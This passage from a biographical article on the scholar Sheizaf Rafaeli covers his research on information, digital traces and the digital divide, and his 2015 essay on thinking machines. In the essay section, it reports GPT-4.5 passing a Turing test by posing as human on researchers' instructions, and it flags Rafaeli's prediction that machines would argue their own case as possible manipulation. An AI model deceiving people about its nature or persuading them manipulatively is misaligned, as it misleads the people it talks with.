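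This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. Players may simply have expected the information to be useful because the game offered it for sale. The sample of 31 people was also small, and a loss in a game is less painful than a loss in business. The larger follow-up makes the gap in prices more credible but doesn't show what causes it.

Owners demand more for exclusive, original information than for a copy, so a system that lets people pass on copies should make them more willing to trade. Rafaeli and Raban suggested that designers consider this when building systems for sharing information as well as selling it.

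### Citizens' advice and an online course

According to Edge, Rafaeli also started the online service of SHIL, Israel's citizens' advice bureau, which helps people understand their rights and deal with public agencies. He and his colleagues later analysed the search queries that brought people to the site and studied the volunteers who answer citizens' questions.

Rafaeli taught "Digital Culture/Clutter" on edX, a platform for online university courses. Such courses can enrol thousands of people, and they raise the problem of lurkers again. In the University of Haifa's profile of him, Rafaeli asked how teachers could tell whether a student in such a course was taking part or even attending. According to the profile, his team was developing software to study learning in online networks.

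## Public writing, policy research and college presidency, 2015 to 2026

Rafaeli reached people outside the university in several ways besides his online course. According to Shenkar's biography, he wrote a weekly column in the business daily Calcalist for a decade, produced a series of programmes for Israel's Broadcast University, and often appeared on radio and television. He published hundreds of columns on Israeli news sites, according to the University of Haifa's profile. He also wrote essays for the magazine Odyssey, including "Multitasking" (2011) and "Why Not Dare Brevity in Research?" (2015).

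### An essay on machines that think

Each year the website Edge asked scientists, writers and other intellectuals a single question. In 2015 it was "What do you think about machines that think?" Nearly 200 people answered, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a post by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In their prompt, the editors contrasted the 1980s, when philosophers argued over whether computers could "really" think, with 2015, when people were asking whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might destroy humanity.

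In *Thinking Machines Are About Communication*, Rafaeli (2015) wrote that thinking machines did not exist yet, and that people would recognize them by how they communicated. The essay appears as "The Moving Goalposts" on pages 342 to 344 of John Brockman's printed collection, *What to Think About Machines That Think*.

The printed title refers to a common complaint among AI researchers. Whenever a computer managed something that people had considered a sign of intelligence, they stopped considering it one, so no success could settle whether machines were intelligent. Rafaeli's examples include calculation, chess, trivia games, speech recognition and translation. Someone in 1960 might have said that a machine would have to think to beat a chess grandmaster. Once one did, the same person could object that it merely searched through possible moves, and demand a machine that could translate.

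Rafaeli therefore proposed a new standard, starting from the ranking of data, information, knowledge and wisdom that is familiar in information systems. Information is smaller in volume than raw data and more relevant, knowledge can be applied, and wisdom helps people avoid trouble that cleverness would only help them escape. Thinking needs data, information and knowledge, but in his view it also needs interaction, because it "is about asking questions, not just answering them". A program translating a letter would come closer to this standard if it asked who was going to read the letter, and rephrased the question when the reply didn't help, instead of only returning a translation.

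He had several further requirements:

- The machine says that it thinks, convincingly and on its own initiative.
- It writes messages unprompted and makes them part of continuing relationships.
- It forms communities with other machines and joins human ones.
- People become interested enough to discuss the matter with it.

The second requirement resembles his 1988 definition of interactivity. He considered the whole test harder than the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

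Rafaeli openly changed the test for machine thinking, and it isn't clear why his new test should be final. Once machines converse well, a sceptic can say that conversation was never the right test. Rafaeli would presumably answer that thinking "implies consciousness and sentience" and that conversation reveals them, but he doesn't explain how it could. Bucy and Tao had made much the same objection to his definition of interactivity.

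Elsewhere in the essay, Rafaeli offered a looser criterion, that machines will "think" when they can convince enough people that they do, much as many owners are convinced that their pets think. This criterion depends on users' impressions, which his definition of interactivity had left out, so a machine could come to count as thinking because people had become more credulous. He also remarked that most people do not interact well. If that is true, many people would do badly on his stricter test, although nobody doubts that they think.

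Later evidence shows that a machine can meet some of his requirements without meeting others. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program, then say which was the person. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, judges chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Rafaeli wanted a machine that would announce itself, but GPT-4.5 passed by hiding what it was, and it did so on the researchers' instructions rather than its own initiative. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in 2026, looks more like the communities of machines he described, but the researcher Lior Zalmanson argues that the agents' posts there are not a social life. Rafaeli's 1988 measure, which counts linked messages, could show whether those posts build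 on one another, but not whether the agents "care enough" to form a bond, as he also required.

Rafaeli had little to say about the dangers in Edge's prompt. He treated warnings about thinking machines as an old cultural habit and expected their arrival to be "less dramatic or traumatic than feared by some". He wrote that it would give people something to worry about, but mostly something to celebrate. His main argument was that people once feared machines that talk, remember or fly, and these are now commonplace. This shows that people get used to machines, not that the machines are safe. Flying became safe partly because people took its dangers seriously and investigated crashes.

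He predicted that thinking machines would argue their own case, and that a true thinking machine would even console people who found its arrival traumatic. Both predictions might alarm a reader worried about manipulation. He did not discuss superintelligence, what a thinking machine might try to achieve, or how people might misuse one.

In the University of Haifa's later profile, he again acknowledged that many people find technological change threatening, and said he saw "tremendous opportunities" in it. He said his team was working on sentiment analysis, in which a program estimates the emotions and attitudes expressed in a text, and he hoped it would help detect hate speech automatically.

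### A thousand Israelis online for a month

In August 2018, Calcalist interviewed Rafaeli about a study of the digital divide, which had found large differences between social groups in internet access and use. Rafaeli accepted the label of optimist and added, "Utopist, even." He said he would rather trade places with his grandchildren than with his grandmother.

*An Innovative Approach for Measuring the Digital Divide in Israel* (Rafaeli, Leck and colleagues, 2018) is a report to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which funded the study. Rafaeli and his colleagues did the research at the Samuel Neaman Institute for National Policy Research, a think tank at the Technion, the technological university in Haifa. Rafaeli is a senior research fellow at the institute according to his Shenkar biography, and a senior research associate according to the University of Haifa.

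Researchers had usually measured the digital divide with surveys. Surveys are expensive, so they are seldom repeated and rarely include enough people from each region to compare regions. Respondents may also misremember what they do online or be unwilling to admit it. International rankings share these weaknesses because many of the indicators they combine into each country's score come from national surveys. Critics add that the rankings depend on which indicators the compilers choose and how they weight them.

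Rafaeli and colleagues instead used digital traces, the records people leave when they use a website or post a message. Rafaeli had long argued for using such records, and in 2000 he and Quentin Jones compared them to archaeological tells, the mounds that form where people have lived for centuries. Traces record what people did rather than what they say they did, and researchers can collect them every month at little cost.

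The study drew on six kinds of data, including the browsing records of a panel of internet users, aggregate figures from the web-traffic company SimilarWeb, and online conversations gathered with a search tool called Buzzilla. According to Calcalist, the researchers followed 1,000 Israelis from 15 October to 15 November 2017 and recorded more than two million actions. That is an average of more than 60 actions per person per day.

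They compared groups by the number of website visits, the variety of sites and the kind of content. Hebrew speakers made twice as many visits as Arabic speakers and 2.4 times as many as Russian speakers. Residents of the Tel Aviv district made five times as many as people in the northern and southern districts. Calcalist reported that the total for men was 33 per cent higher than for women, but it described the totals as numbers of websites, whereas the researchers had counted visits, including repeat visits to the same site.

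Many of Israel's Arabic speakers live in the north, so the regional and language gaps partly overlap. The totals are averages, which a few very heavy users may have raised.

The researchers found the clearest differences in the kind of content people used.

| Groups compared | Used more by the first group | Used more by the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Search, entertainment, finance, dating | Health |
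| Older and younger people | Email, health, shopping | Entertainment |
| More and less educated people | News, finance, work and study, government services and benefits | Entertainment, messaging and social networks, gambling |
| Higher and lower incomes | Travel | Entertainment, messaging and social networks |

Most of this agreed with earlier surveys. Rafaeli and colleagues took the agreement as evidence that traces could replace surveys. The agreement also suggests that the surveys had been more reliable than their critics feared, at least about which groups use which content. The stronger argument for traces is that they are cheaper and allow continuous measurement. Traces cannot entirely replace questionnaires, because a record of visits does not include a person's income or religion, which researchers usually have to ask about.

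The researchers were surprised to find that ultra-Orthodox users, whose religious leaders try to restrict internet use, visited a wider variety of sites than any other group. Calcalist reported that ultra-Orthodox men visited media sites 2.5 times as often as secular men, and online forums 2.6 times as often. But the panel included only internet users, and ultra-Orthodox people who go online despite their leaders' disapproval may be unusually keen, so the result is weak evidence about the community as a whole. Rafaeli called the idea that the ultra-Orthodox are not online a stereotype, but described the restrictions on their young people as a disaster.

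### Finding out about benefits

The researchers looked more closely at how people use the internet to claim benefits and other legal entitlements, a subject related to the citizens' advice service Rafaeli had started. They compared several sources of data, including visits to Kol-Zchut, an Israeli website that explains people's rights. Younger users were the most active, while older people more often needed someone else, such as a relative, to act for them. Facebook was the most popular social network for discussing benefits, and discussion increased when the news media covered the subject.

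People also had trouble finding a benefit if they did not know its name. A new mother who searches for "money after birth" may miss a page headed "maternity allowance". Rafaeli and colleagues therefore advised the National Insurance Institute, which pays most Israeli benefits, to find out what words people use for each one and adapt its website. This is one of their most useful recommendations, because the problem is directly visible in the search records and the institute can fix it without changing anyone's behaviour. Rafaeli kept working on the subject with Frida Elek-BenMoshe, who had advised the team as a doctoral student. In 2024 they published "'Asking for a friend'", a study of people who ask about benefits on behalf of others.

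Many of the other recommendations were for campaigns to raise awareness. The researchers wanted women and poorer people to learn more about finance online, for example, and men to make more use of health services. Such campaigns will help if people stay away because they don't know what is available, but the traces show only who visits a site, not why others don't. A woman may rarely visit her bank's website because her husband manages their account, and a healthy young man may have no reason to look up symptoms.

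In his interview with Calcalist, Rafaeli argued that governments should spend less effort on handing out computers and more on helping people use them. He cited Computer for Every Child as the kind of programme politicians like, and called underuse of the internet "the new type of illiteracy". The findings support him in part, since groups with internet access still use it very differently. But more use is not always better. Young men with low incomes and little education were the heaviest users of gambling sites, and the researchers recommended action against this.

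### Privacy

Browsing records can reveal that someone has looked up an illness or visited a dating site, which makes them far more private than the public messages that ProjectH's members had argued over. Rafaeli and colleagues nevertheless wrote that one advantage of traces is that researchers usually don't need people's permission to record them.

They did see a need for rules, and their first recommendation was that the Ministry of Science and Technology draw up a protocol for using digital traces. It would cover how researchers collect and combine data, who else may use it, and what penalties they face for breaking the terms. The company or agency that owns the data would have to anonymize it before passing it on.

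Removing names may not be enough to keep people anonymous. A record that combines age, region, religion and income with a month of browsing could describe only one person in a small town, whom a neighbour might recognise from a few details. The risk grows when researchers link several sources. The team wanted to encourage such linking, as well as permanent collections of traces at bodies such as the National Library. Rules on access and penalties would therefore matter at least as much as anonymity.

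### President of Shenkar

Shenkar appointed Rafaeli president in February 2020, and he took office that April, soon after the Covid-19 pandemic closed Israel's campuses. He came from universities with large research programmes to a college that calls its combination of design and engineering a "third culture".

The public record of his presidency consists mostly of appointments and partnerships. During his term, Shenkar announced Terry Schreuer, a professor of visual communication, as dean of its design faculty. More recently, Rafaeli and Yonatan Even Tov, the college's chief executive, attended the signing of an agreement with Phoenix Holdings, one of Israel's largest financial groups. According to Ynetnews' *Shenkar, Phoenix launch partnership to link academia and industry*, Phoenix will support Shenkar's programmes and host a laboratory for engineering, design and art at Phoenix's new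 Elef Complex, where the college will also teach. Shenkar hopes the arrangement will improve its graduates' job prospects. The announcement described plans whose results cannot yet be judged, and it gave no sum of money.

He has not left the post. Shenkar's management page still lists him as president and as a member of the Executive Committee.

He has also continued to publish. In 2025 he, Michal Rinott and Noam Tractinsky presented "Interpersonal Synchrony Over a Distance" at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They studied how network disturbances affect people trying to synchronise with each other remotely, and whether this changes how they treat one another afterwards. The subject is close to his earlier work on response latency. Another 2025 paper of his, on carbon nanotube yarns in electronic textiles, was much closer to Shenkar's fields than to his own.

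### Board seats and honours

Rafaeli has sat on the boards of several charities. According to Shenkar's biography, these include Milestones for Life, which supports people with disabilities; Al-Manara, which works with disabled people in Arab society; NPTech, which helps non-profit organisations use technology; and "Wikimedia", which could mean the American foundation that runs Wikipedia or one of the independent chapters in many countries.

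Rafaeli probably served on the board of Wikimedia Israel, the local chapter. The University of Haifa's profile lists him on the "Wikimedia Foundation Board of Governors", but the foundation's governing body is called the Board of Trustees, and Shenkar lists the seat among those at Israeli organisations. He and Yaron Ariel had published a study in 2008 on why people contribute to Wikipedia.

He served in the scientific management of Learning in a Networked Society, an Israeli centre of research excellence, and on the editorial board of the Open University's publishing house. He was also a juror for the Stockholm Challenge, a prize for computing projects that benefit the public.

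Shenkar's biography lists three awards of his own, without dates:

- The Young Researcher Award of the American Educational Research Association.
- The "Angels in the Net" trophy (Malachim Bareshet in Hebrew), an Israeli award.
- The Ben-Gurion Award.

It does not name the bodies that gave the second and third.

Shenkar also credits him with hundreds of articles and more than 10,000 citations. The University of Haifa's profile, which has a 2019 copyright date, gives the same citation figure, so the total is probably higher now. Neither institution says which index it used, and totals vary because some indexes count only articles in selected journals, while others include books, theses and conference papers.
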